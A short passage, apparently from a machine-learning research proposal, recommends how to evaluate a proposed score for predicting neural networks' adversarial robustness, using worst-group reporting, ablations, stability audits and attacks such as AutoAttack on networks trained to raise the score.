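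The trial should report the worst result across the held-out groups as well as the average, as Dziugaite and colleagues recommend for theories of ordinary generalization. It should also report how many of the most robust networks each score finds, because the best-correlated proxy in *ZAPS* failed at the top of the ranking. Removing one family of measures at a time would show whether flatness, boundary geometry and effective dimension each add anything to the other two.

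Two further checks would test whether the score is reliable for networks other than the original ones. The first is a stability audit like the one Zhang and Louis propose, with small changes to both the weights and the training. The second is to train new networks to improve the score, then attack them with AutoAttack and with an attack designed for those networks. If the score rises but robust accuracy does not, the score may still help compare existing networks, but it is unsafe as a training objective.
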